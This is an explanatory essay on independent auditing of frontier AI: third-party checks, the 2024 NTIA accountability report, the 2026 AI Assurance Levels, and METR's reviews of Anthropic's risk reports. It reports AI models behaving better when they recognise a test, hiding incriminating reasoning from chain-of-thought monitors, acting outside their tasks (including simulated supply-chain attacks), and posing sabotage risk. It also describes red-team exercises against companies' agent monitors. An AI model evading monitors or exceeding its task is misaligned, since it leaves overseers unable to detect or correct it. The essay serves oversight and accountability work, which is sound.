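# Independent Auditing of AI Systems: Outside Auditors, Supervised Tests and Custody of Evidence

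## What an independent audit is and where AI testing lacks one

In an independent audit of an AI system, an outside body that the developer does not control checks the developer's claims about the system's safety and security. Airlines and makers of electrical goods have been subject to outside checks for decades, but AI developers mostly have not. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind test their own models before release and report the results in a system card, a document that describes a model's abilities, risks and safeguards. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration considered outside audits in a 2024 report on AI accountability, and developers have since given some outsiders access, on terms that vary considerably.

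### Tests, assessments and audits

An evaluation is a test or set of tests that measures what an AI system can do or tends to do, for instance how often a coding model deletes files it should leave alone. Red-teaming is testing in which people act as attackers and try to get past a model's safeguards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "assessment" as the broad word for work that measures something, verifies a specific claim, or does both. An audit is a more demanding assessment in which the auditor checks claims, systems and practices against stated criteria and reaches a conclusion that others can rely on. A good test score alone is not an audit result, because someone must also decide what score is good enough and check how the company got it.

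It also matters who does the checking. A first-party check is a company's check of itself. A second-party check comes from the other side of a deal, usually a customer. A third-party check comes from someone who did not build the product, does not buy or use it, and has no stake in the result. With an electric kettle, for example, the manufacturer's engineers test whether it overheats (first party). A supermarket chain considering whether to stock it sends its own inspector to the factory (second party). A laboratory such as Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-testing organisation, tests the kettle against a safety standard and certifies it if it passes (third party). The manufacturer pays for the certificate, and Brundage and colleagues note that companies will do so voluntarily if people avoid products without one.

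In AI testing, the term "third-party" does not always mean an independent check. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, applies it even to specialists whom a developer brings in because its own staff lack the expertise or the time (*Third-Party Assessments*, 2025). Such specialists may greatly improve the developer's testing, but they add to it rather than check it.

### One safety claim, from test to publication

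OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the model "is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol", its predecessor, meaning roughly that it keeps more closely to what its makers and users intend. As partial evidence, it cites a simulation on more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in which Astra drew roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as Sol.

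OpenAI chose the test, as developers normally do. An outsider can see which tests appear in the card, but not whether the company ran others and left them out. Public information rarely reveals whether a developer softened or withheld bad findings, Brundage and colleagues warn. (OpenAI did volunteer some bad news here: it reported that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol.)

The company also keeps the test questions internal. This keeps them off the public web, where a model in training might pick them up, but it also means that nobody outside can rerun the comparison. Outsiders would most like to know how closely the tests resembled the training, and they have only the company's account of that. Six days after the release, OpenAI amended the card to clarify which alignment tests its staff had built after training, and how the training related to a "honeypot" test, which tempts a model to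 misbehave.

The developer chooses which version of the model to test, which tools it may use and which safeguards stay on, and these choices affect the scores. OpenAI ran one set of safety benchmarks with system-level safeguards off, and cautioned that its figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it first launched. An outsider can query the public model but cannot confirm that it is the model OpenAI tested. Setup mistakes can also affect published scores. On September 22 OpenAI revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a set of health-related test conversations, because the test had been misconfigured.

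The developer runs the test on its own systems, normally with no outsider watching. Outsiders have to trust its account of how many times staff ran the test and whether they dropped a run that went badly. A model may also recognise a test and behave better during it. OpenAI lists this "evaluation awareness" among the limits of its alignment results.

The developer again does the scoring, and must judge what counts as misaligned and where "higher severity" begins. The drop in flags could also have more than one cause. OpenAI found Astra less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. If the flagging relied on that reasoning, some of the improvement may be misbehaviour that went undetected. Complete transcripts would help to settle this, but the developer keeps the logs and outsiders see the excerpts it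 selects, so they cannot confirm that the record is complete and unaltered.

OpenAI's staff also write the card and sometimes revise it. On September 9 they removed a plot from a section on how models reason about their graders, "to reduce confusion", and added examples. Versions for a wider audience can also omit caveats. The short web version, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), repeats the "better aligned" claim and the figure of 54,000 tasks. It omits a sentence from the same paragraph of the card that directs readers to the limitations that evaluation awareness introduces, so readers have to follow a link to find it.

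Last, the company decides when and where to publish. Outsiders can check at least part of this step, because OpenAI keeps a dated change log and anyone with a saved copy can compare versions. Anthropic likewise assessed its own model, Claude Opus 5, and reported no new concerning alignment properties in its *System Card* (2026).

None of this is evidence that OpenAI's figure is wrong. But a reader can trust the figure only as far as they trust OpenAI. Three things are missing:

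- **An independent auditor.** This is a competent body outside the developer's control that checks a claim against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. Without one, the company that makes the claim also judges whether the evidence is good enough.
- **A proctor.** This is someone other than the developer who runs or watches the test, under conditions fixed beforehand. Without one, the only witness to the settings and the number of attempts is the company that hopes for a good score.
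- **A chain of custody.** This is a documented record of who held a piece of evidence, when, and what they did to it. Without one, an outsider cannot tell whether test questions reached the model early (contamination) or whether someone edited the logs afterwards.

Even if these gaps were filled, companies' claims would be hard to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that what companies publish about the risk of losing control of AI is too high-level and imprecise to verify or disprove cleanly. For example, a claim that a model is "better aligned" is hard to test because there is no settled way to measure alignment. Cotra would have outside investigators focus first on producing new evidence about the risks and verify companies' claims later. They would need deep access for either task.

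### The outside testing that already exists

Outsiders do test frontier models (the most capable ones), sometimes before release. The most prominent private evaluator is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies advanced AI agents. METR has taken no funding from AI companies, though it uses a significant amount of free model access from them. METR's *Updates*, a running list of its work, includes pre-deployment evaluations of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September. It also lists two three-week exercises, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, in which METR staff attacked the systems that each company uses to monitor its own AI agents. A colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, joined the OpenAI exercise. Both exercises revealed new vulnerabilities.

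Governments also test models. The UK AI Security Institute has evaluated frontier systems since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and the United States has a counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Brundage and colleagues credit the two with finding safety problems that developers then dealt with before release. The UK institute also tested Astra. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that in a minority of cases the model still went outside its task, even when the instructions made the limits explicit, and that some of those actions were simulated supply-chain attacks. This result is useful context for OpenAI's claim but doesn't refute it, since a model can be better than its predecessor and still do such things.

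The public often learns the results of outside tests from the developer's own document. OpenAI reported the UK institute's test of GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in a subsection of its card for that model. Anthropic gave METR's testing one sentence in the summary of its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, saying the testing was consistent with Anthropic's own conclusion.

METR also reviews risk reports, in which a developer presents evidence and argues for a conclusion about how dangerous its models are. For the first review, in October 2025, METR used Anthropic's internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. In March, METR (2026) worked from an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. The reviewers sometimes disagree with the company. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion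 about the risks of automated AI research, in part because the sample in a survey of model use was too small and the questions too coarse for the survey to be strong evidence. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

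Other reviews rest on less evidence. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used only Anthropic's internal report, and they described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, and made no redactions. Reviewers working this way can spot a conclusion that does not follow from the evidence in the report, but they are unlikely to notice evidence that the company left out.

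Outside evaluators gained more access to AI companies in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic had signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, and in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) it announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, on November 16. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. Even evaluators with very good access can still be limited in what they publish. For METR's *Independent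 Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could share their broadest conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative.

This employee-like access goes well beyond what most outside evaluators get. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most had the same access as any ordinary user, and their tests were one-off snapshots. By their full definition, auditing did not yet exist, though they counted METR's October 2025 review among the first audits at the lowest of their four proposed levels of assurance. Employee-like access does not by itself supply a chain of custody, because an evaluator who can read a log may still be unable to show that the log is complete.

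### Why outsiders, and why developers hesitate

Brundage and colleagues give two main reasons not to leave safety testing to the developer. Close-knit teams tend to share blind spots and keep their doubts to themselves, and a company that wants to launch on time pressures its safety staff to narrow their tests or sign off early. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters, where regulators deferred too much to Boeing's certification of its own work. Without outside checks, a careless developer can also make the same safety claims as a careful one while spending less. Outside auditors can fail too, as they did at Enron and Wirecard. Brundage and colleagues trace such failures to auditors' dependence on a few large clients. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations likely to do this auditing, including METR and Apollo Research.

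Developers have reasons for caution besides avoiding bad news, and one is protecting trade secrets. Anthropic says it cannot publish information about computing power and training, and the Frontier Model Forum points out that repeating a test exactly may expose a company's methods or require infrastructure that it cannot securely share. Financial auditors routinely handle highly sensitive information, so trade secrets seem to be a reason to set careful terms for auditors rather than exclude them.

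Security is a harder problem because details of a model's weaknesses could help attackers, and each new evaluator is another place to steal them from. In March 2026, attackers stole a key for using public models from METR, and in May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data. METR (2026) believes that neither group got anything sensitive, but called both incidents near-misses. METR (2026) has outlined its precautions, which include six levels of confidentiality and codenames for unreleased models. The tests themselves can also cause problems. IT Brief New Zealand reported that Anthropic planned tighter controls on outside partners' test environments after finding signs that its models might have reached the internet during cyber tests.

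Speed matters because developers update their models often, and a thorough replication takes a lot of time and computing power. Waiting for the auditor may delay a launch, but launching before the audit is finished may leave the public with an audit of a model that has since changed. Brundage and colleagues accept that some findings could become misleading within days or weeks.

Qualified auditors are also in short supply. The Frontier Model Forum wrote in August 2025 that few outside organisations could carry out rigorous and secure assessments, and that without technical standards their results were hard to compare. The Forum represents the companies that such assessments would constrain, but advocates of auditing also list the lack of auditors among their most urgent problems. Funding has started to arrive, with METR reporting in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71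 million in six months.

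## The 2024 NTIA report on AI accountability

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, advises the President on telecommunications and information policy. Most of its work concerns broadband access and the radio spectrum. On April 13, 2023, it published a request for public comment with 34 questions about how to hold companies accountable for the risks and harms of their AI systems. It asked in particular which policies would help AI audits develop. The agency received more than 1,440 comments, and an NTIA employee read each one. It published its conclusions on March 27, 2024, in the *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024).

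NTIA's press release (2024) mentioned the 1,400 comments, but that number is a poor measure of opinion on audits. Individuals sent about 1,250 of them, and nearly half of these people were alarmed about AI companies training on copyrighted work. Most of the arguments about auditing that Goodman cites came from the 175 or so organisations that commented. Roughly 48% of these were companies and trade associations, 37% were advocacy groups and 15% were universities and other research bodies.

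### The accountability chain

Goodman describes accountability as a chain that runs from information to evaluation to consequences. Developers document how they built and tested a system, disclose the main points and give outsiders access to it. Independent evaluators use that information to check the system. Courts, regulators and customers then act on what the evaluators find.

Take an imaginary phone app that photographs moles and claims to catch 95% of melanomas, a dangerous skin cancer. It would pass along the chain like this:

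- **Information.** The maker records where its training photos came from, which skin tones they show and how it arrived at 95%. It publishes a short version and lets an auditor run the app on new photos.
- **Evaluation.** The auditor uses photos of moles that doctors have already biopsied. The app lives up to its claim on pale skin but catches only 70% of melanomas on dark skin. The maker's records suggest why, since very few of the training photos showed dark skin.
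- **Consequences.** The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices false advertising, can challenge the 95% claim. Hospitals can buy a different product, and a patient whose cancer the app missed has evidence for a lawsuit.

If the maker keeps no records, the auditor can still measure the gap but will struggle to explain it, and cannot rule out that some test photos were also in the training set. If nobody audits the app, few patients could judge the disclosures on the website, and the FTC has to notice the problem and build a case by itself. If there are no consequences, the maker can ignore a damning audit and keep selling the app.

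In a similar case in 2015, the FTC alleged that the sellers of melanoma-detection apps had deceived customers about what their algorithms could do. A settlement barred the sellers from making deceptive health claims. So the last link in the chain already existed for this kind of product, but it applied only after the apps were on the market.

Medicine also has checks that most uses of AI lack. Makers of riskier medical devices generally have to submit them to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before marketing them, and the FDA keeps a database of incidents discovered afterwards. Goodman suggests considering both for high-risk AI, but warns that review before release could slow or discourage development.

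### The eight recommendations

NTIA made eight recommendations to the federal government, in three groups:

- **Guidance.** Agencies should work with outside groups on guidelines for audits and auditors, on standard disclosures (such as an AI version of the nutrition label), and on how liability law applies when an AI system causes harm.
- **Support.** The government should pay for the people and tools that evaluation needs, including test datasets, computing power and federal staff who can review an evaluation. It should also fund research into testing.
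- **Regulation.** Agencies should require independent evaluations of high-risk systems where needed. The government should build up a capacity to deal with AI risks that cut across sectors, which could include national registries of high-risk systems, incidents and audits. It should also require its own suppliers and grantees to manage AI risks soundly.

### What an audit should cover, and who should have to have one

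Goodman uses the word "audit" only for independent evaluations, not for a company's checks of itself. The simplest kind of audit tests whether a system does what its maker claims. This is useful because the answer can often be a plain yes or no, and because consumer protection law already penalises false claims. It suits a claim like "catches 95% of melanomas" much better than a claim that a model is "better aligned" than its predecessor. However, the auditor has little to check if the company makes few or modest claims.

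For this reason Goodman wants audits to apply substantive criteria too, whatever the company has claimed. An auditor would ask whether the developer has reduced the risks far enough, whether its data are good enough for the purpose, and whether it has told users about the system's limits. The auditor would also look at the company's internal controls, for example whether the system is reviewed by someone who has real authority and no direct part in building it.

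NTIA's sixth recommendation is that agencies require independent evaluations "as needed", in some cases both before release and at intervals afterwards. NTIA did not call for auditing every high-risk system immediately. Goodman concedes that auditing may be too immature for a blanket requirement and that some rules may need a delayed start. She also expects requirements to make auditing mature faster, presumably because few people will train as auditors until someone has to hire them. In a fact sheet published the same day, NTIA (2024) left out these caveats and told agencies that they "should require" independent audits of high-risk systems.

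Deciding which systems are high-risk is hard when a model has many possible uses. Goodman points to draft guidance for federal agencies from the Office of Management and Budget. The draft listed uses of AI that agencies should presume to affect people's safety or rights, with exemptions depending on context. This approach works for a hiring tool or a medical device, but less well for a general-purpose model whose developer cannot foresee all its uses.

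NTIA recommended research into tools for auditors, including reliable tests of capability and safety that work across many kinds of AI system, and software that lets evaluators examine parts of a model without exposing personal data or trade secrets. One version of this software, "structured transparency", would let an auditor run specific queries on a company's data without receiving a copy of it.

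### No agreed standards

Commenters disagreed about whether anyone could audit AI before there were agreed criteria. Goodman concludes that the lack of consensus technical standards is a barrier to checking AI systems, and perhaps a bigger one for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products build on. The accounting firm PwC commented that without accepted standards, readers cannot tell from the word "audit" how much work the auditor did or how much confidence the findings deserve.

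Standards bodies were working on this, but slowly. The International Organization for Standardization usually takes about three years to publish a standard after it is proposed. Goodman found that reading the standards commenters had cited would cost more than $1,700. Industry also has more influence over the process than any other group.

A more basic difficulty is that technical bodies are reluctant to settle questions of value. A standard may describe how to measure the difference in a hiring tool's error rates between men and women without specifying how large a difference is acceptable. A company can then meet the standard with a tool that most people would call unfair. Goodman therefore wants law or regulation to set the limits. Until standards exist, she wants auditors to publish their methods and their criteria for independence, so that others can judge the audit.

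### Independence against supply

Goodman thinks it is relatively uncontroversial that auditors should meet a professional standard of independence, and cites two models. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron scandal, defines independence for financial auditors. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires annual audits of the largest online platforms, and an auditor's independence depends partly on what other services it sold to the platform in the previous 12 months.

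Some commenters doubted that formal rules would be enough. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, warned that companies may avoid rigorous auditors and hire less thorough ones.

Stricter rules also shrink the small pool of potential auditors, since many people who understand AI systems work for, or have ties to, the companies that build them. Looser rules would allow more auditors but might lead to worse audits. Goodman calls this a dilemma and does not resolve it. She hopes certification programmes for auditors will help, though overly strict ones could make the shortage worse. She also wants the government to be able to run evaluations itself in case private auditors fall short.

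### How the commenters divided

The AFL-CIO, the largest US federation of trade unions, wanted mandatory audits. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, wanted them for developers of foundation models, before and after release. The US Chamber of Commerce and the Business Roundtable, which represent large companies, preferred voluntary measures. BSA, a software trade association, wanted the law to require companies to assess the impact of high-risk systems, but not to require an outside audit.

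AI developers also disagreed with each other. Anthropic recommended mandatory adversarial testing before release, with access for researchers or the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). OpenAI favoured voluntary commitments on pre-release testing but supported government licensing for future models more capable than any shown to be safe.

TechNet, a technology industry group, called mandatory third-party audits premature, which leaves open whether it would accept them once standards exist. Other critics feared that audits would do too little. The advocacy groups Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC argued that rules relying mainly on audits tend to strengthen the biggest companies and burden small ones, especially when companies audit themselves or hire contractors to do it. Goodman takes the worry about weak audits seriously, and in an earlier article she and Julia Trehu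 coined the term "audit-washing" for the use of weak criteria to make a system look better than it is.

### Auditors or engineers

The Center for Data Innovation, part of the Washington think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, objected to the report the day it came out. In *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024), analyst Hodan Omaar argued that policy should encourage businesses to hire more AI developers and engineers, "not divert those resources to hiring more auditors and lawyers". Omaar preferred voluntary frameworks because they can adapt as AI changes.

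Commenters had raised objections similar to those in the release-day statement before the report came out. The Chamber of Commerce's technology arm put the cost of an audit at hundreds of thousands of dollars. The Certification Working Group replied that this was modest next to the cost of developing a system. Goodman accepts that audits burden small businesses most and lists ways to make them cheaper. A shared board could write the audit standards once, auditors could build on a company's internal assessments, and government or trade associations could help companies comply. On voluntary frameworks, she answers that some measures should be compulsory, depending on the risk. She also argues that good evaluation could help AI development, and quotes the AI researcher Rumman Chowdhury, who compares it to brakes, which let people feel comfortable driving fast.

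These replies address the price of an audit better than they address Omaar's point about staff. Goodman wants to train auditors in machine learning, statistics and engineering, so they would come from much the same pool as the engineers Omaar wants companies to hire. A few auditors would make little difference to a developer with billions of dollars to spend, but they might to a start-up. That is a reason to limit compulsory audits to systems that could do serious harm.

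### What became of the recommendations

NTIA could not carry out most of its recommendations itself, and many of them built on Executive Order 14110, President Biden's October 2023 order on AI. The day after the report came out, OMB issued the final version of its guidance to federal agencies, memorandum M-24-10, which required them to test any AI they used that affected rights or safety. Agencies also had to have the AI evaluated by people who had not helped to develop it, though these could be the agency's own staff. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, a new body within NIST that NTIA had urged Congress to support, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their models before release. No general federal requirement for outside audits followed.

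President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025. Three days later, he signed Executive Order 14179, which directed officials to review what agencies had done under Biden's order and to revise the OMB guidance. The revised guidance, memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025, still required testing before use and impact assessments for "high-impact" AI in government. In June, the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which continued to test models.

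NTIA's support recommendations survived the change of administration best. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, called for guidelines to help agencies evaluate AI, places to test it and research into how to measure it. It also backed the National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing power and data that NTIA had wanted Congress to establish. The plan did not include mandatory audits or auditor certification. Outside auditing returned to White House policy in the September 2026 accord, as a voluntary commitment by the companies that signed.

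## The 2026 frontier auditing proposal and its levels of assurance

The NTIA report left open how much work an auditor should do before calling the result an audit. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published by Brundage and colleagues in January 2026, proposed to answer that question with four grades of audit, called AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which show readers how much confidence an auditor's conclusion deserves.

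The paper has 48 authors. The first, Miles Brundage, used to work at OpenAI and cofounded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit think tank that launched with the paper. AVERI wants every frontier developer to undergo outside audits. It plans to run pilot audits, build tools and help write standards, but it does not intend to become a large auditor itself. Brundage lists its donors in *The Launch of AVERI*. They include foundations, the AI Underwriting Company and some current and former employees of frontier AI companies. No donor provides most of the money. Five companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have offered AVERI free use of their models.

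### What the proposal would audit

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as verifying a developer's claims about safety and security, and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards. "Frontier" here means general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. Both tasks require deep, secure access to non-public information. Evaluating developers against standards addresses Goodman's worry about companies that claim very little.

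The paper sets out eight design principles. An audit should cover four kinds of risk, look at the whole company, state its level of assurance and stay current as systems change. Auditors should have enough access, be independent and expert, use rigorous methods and report their results clearly. The four kinds of risk are:

- **Intentional misuse**, such as criminals using a model for cyberattacks or fraud.
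- **Unintended behaviour**, such as an AI agent permanently deleting important files, or resisting human control.
- **Information security**, such as theft of a model or of users' data.
- **Emergent social phenomena**, such as users becoming emotionally dependent on a chatbot, or a chatbot encouraging self-harm.

The authors compared this list with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms. The list covered all of them except incidents that involved no frontier system, such as those with Waymo's self-driving cars, and incidents that did little harm. It deliberately leaves out slow changes to society, such as people losing skills they hand over to AI. Developers' own safety policies fully covered only one of the four categories, information security, so an auditor who held companies only to those policies would miss much of the list.

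The paper bases its case for auditing whole companies on what it calls abstraction errors, in which an auditor draws a wrong conclusion about a company from accurate findings about one part of it. For example, a developer's public chatbot may pass every test while the company's researchers use a more capable model internally with fewer safeguards. Engineers may give the chatbot a new tool or loosen a filter a week after the audit. A customer may build the chatbot into an agent that causes harm through a series of steps that each look innocent. The company may also guard its public website well but keep the model itself on a poorly protected server.

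Auditors would therefore examine a company's models and software, its computing hardware and its governance. Hardware matters partly because computing power that the company can't account for may have gone into a model the auditor doesn't know about. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a step in this direction. It assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, which tests of public products could easily miss.

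### The four levels

The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues gave these rough estimates in January 2026, and stressed that the costs were very uncertain:

| Level | Typical length | Estimated cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Several months or more | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
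| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 assumed that significant investment would begin soon.

To see how the levels differ, suppose a developer claims that nobody can steal the weights of its best model. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief who copied them could run the model without the developer's safeguards.

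**AAL-1** covers a single system. The auditor can query several versions of the model, read its chain of thought and switch off the filters that block dangerous requests. The company also provides some internal documents, interviews with key staff and written statements about training. The auditor largely trusts this material, so an AAL-1 audit can catch glaring problems but not deliberate concealment or a policy that staff ignore. The paper's example of a justified conclusion is that three weeks of testing turned up no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. To assess the security of the model's weights, the auditor could read the security policy and interview the head of security. A report of no obvious gaps would be only weak evidence that a thief couldn't steal the weights.

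**AAL-2** auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They see samples of training and testing logs, records of computing use, reports of past incidents and the company's safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. They interview staff in several departments, rerun some of the company's tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. This should expose sloppiness and cherry-picked results, but the auditors still assume that their samples are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving them. For example, they could compare the list of people allowed to copy the model's weights with the logs of who did, and hire specialists to attempt a break-in. They could then conclude that the controls they sampled worked as described, but a server outside the sample might still be unprotected.

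At **AAL-3**, auditors can examine any system or decision, with full access to the company's models and training data. Automated monitoring shows them changes as they happen, and they track computing power closely enough to notice a large secret training run. They would check every important protection around the weights and could conclude that the claim was very likely true. They would still have to trust that the monitoring equipment works, though a clever enough company might tamper with it, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. The paper says a very suspicious outsider would therefore not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high.

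An **AAL-4** conclusion should hold even if a rich and determined company is trying to cheat. The paper proposes this level for uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China. Several independently chosen teams would make unannounced inspections, check records produced by the hardware and take sample chips apart to look for tampering. They would not have to rely on the company's statement of how many copies of the weights exist. Even then, they could not rule out a completely new method of theft or an unknown flaw in the cryptography.

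Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They considered AAL-3 very difficult at the time and AAL-4 infeasible. The main obstacle is that the auditor has to show that nothing important is missing. One of their examples is an employee who carries a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. This takes minutes and may leave little trace, so it is very hard to prove that it never happened, and the details that would reassure an outsider may also help a thief.

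The authors also expected auditors to eventually face AI systems that could plan ways to undermine an audit. In January, they thought this was at least a few months off.

### Why findings expire

A developer can change how its product behaves without changing the model, for instance by rewriting its standing instructions or relaxing a filter. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each audit to state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings. If one of these changes significantly, the certificate would lapse or drop to a lower grade until the auditor reviews the system again.

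They would match the timing of checks to how fast things change:

- **Periodic checks**, once or twice a year, would cover governance, safety culture, general security and the handling of incidents.
- **Event-triggered checks** would follow a new training run, a release or a serious incident.
- **Continuous checks** would use software to watch for changes in the product's behaviour, its settings and how people use it.

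In the example of the weights, an annual check would review the security team and its rules. An attempted break-in would trigger a special check, and software would raise an alarm whenever someone moved an unusually large amount of data. It is hard to decide which changes are big enough to require a new audit. Developers update their products constantly, so a strict rule would have auditors starting again every few days, while a loose one would leave outdated certificates in force. According to the proposal, there is no consensus yet on which changes should count.

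A recent lapse at Anthropic is a good argument for continuous checks. According to a security commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier (an automated filter). Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons as a result. An annual audit could have missed the gap for most of that time.

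Reviews also take a while to come out. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) appeared in mid-August but covered the models the company had on July 15. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a month's delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed like quite a while. METR published its review of the section on automated research on November 5, almost four months after the July 15 cut-off. By then Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5.

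### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. They are the best evidence so far of what an outside check at the lower levels can achieve.

The first concerned sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) had concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that there was a very low but not negligible risk that such actions by Anthropic's models would contribute to a catastrophe. METR agreed that the risk was low in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Its main objection was that Claude Opus 4 might pursue bad aims almost by instinct, without writing anything incriminating in its chain of thought.

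During that review, METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions. One was that Anthropic had not penalised the model in training for revealing bad intentions in its chain of thought, since such a penalty might teach the model to hide them. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR's questions led Anthropic to find a mistake it had missed, but METR depended on Anthropic to look for the evidence and report it honestly. METR tried to check the answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but had completed only one interview when it published.

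In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low. It said it was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. METR was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad aims from the company's tests, because the model might recognise that it was being tested. Anthropic also told METR privately that one of its published experiments, which tested whether the model could carry out a suspicious task without attracting attention, had methodological problems and probably overstated the model's ability. This was mildly reassuring about the model, but it made METR slightly more inclined to expect undetected mistakes in the other experiments.

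METR's criticism in May was stronger. Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The company asked them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so employees who put the chance at 40% and at zero would have given the same answer. Five employees chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold, though one of the five had never directly said so. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from outside the report, including its own tests. It would probably have disagreed based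 on the original report's evidence alone.

The two reviews in the autumn of 2026 covered different parts of the August report. Jurkovic and colleagues examined misalignment in October, using only the internal report. METR reviewed automated research in November and also had extensive other non-public data. Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher true figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was technically defensible, but readers could not have known how close the estimate was to two.

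The first four reviews all seem to belong at AAL-1, where Brundage and colleagues put the first, because METR worked largely from documents and answers that Anthropic supplied. The November review involved access more typical of AAL-2, but it covered one kind of risk rather than the whole company. None of the first four would reliably have caught a developer trying to manipulate the process. It could leave a bad result out of its report, answer follow-up questions falsely and steer the auditor towards friendly employees. There is no sign that Anthropic did any of this, but an AAL-1 review would look much the same if it had.

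METR's testing of Claude Opus 5.5 before its release was an evaluation rather than an audit, because METR did not set out to verify that Anthropic had complied with any specific threshold in its policies. METR (2026) had ten business days of access and ran five tasks to help judge whether AI was dramatically accelerating Anthropic's research. Its access was similar to that at AAL-1.

### The industry's narrower version

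The Frontier Model Forum published its report on third-party assessments five months before the auditing proposal. The report describes how outsiders can confirm a developer's results, test its models with different methods or supply expertise that the developer lacks. It covers tests of dangerous capabilities and safeguards but explicitly excludes wider auditing and checks of regulatory compliance, so a company could follow all of it without letting an outsider examine its governance.

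The two documents agree on many practical problems. In the Forum's terms, most of METR's work on the risk reports would count as "holistic review", in which an outsider checks whether the evidence supports the developer's conclusion. The Forum warns that such reviews capture a single moment, and that documentation describes how safeguards are supposed to work rather than how they perform under stress.

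Brundage and colleagues disagree with the Forum about who should be in charge. Under the Forum's approach, developers bring in outsiders "where appropriate" and give them only the minimum information they need. A company's own staff can also carry out some of the open-ended assessments if they are independent enough of the team that ran the original tests. Brundage and colleagues do not count internal auditors as independent, and they want the outside auditor to be able to widen an investigation when something looks wrong.

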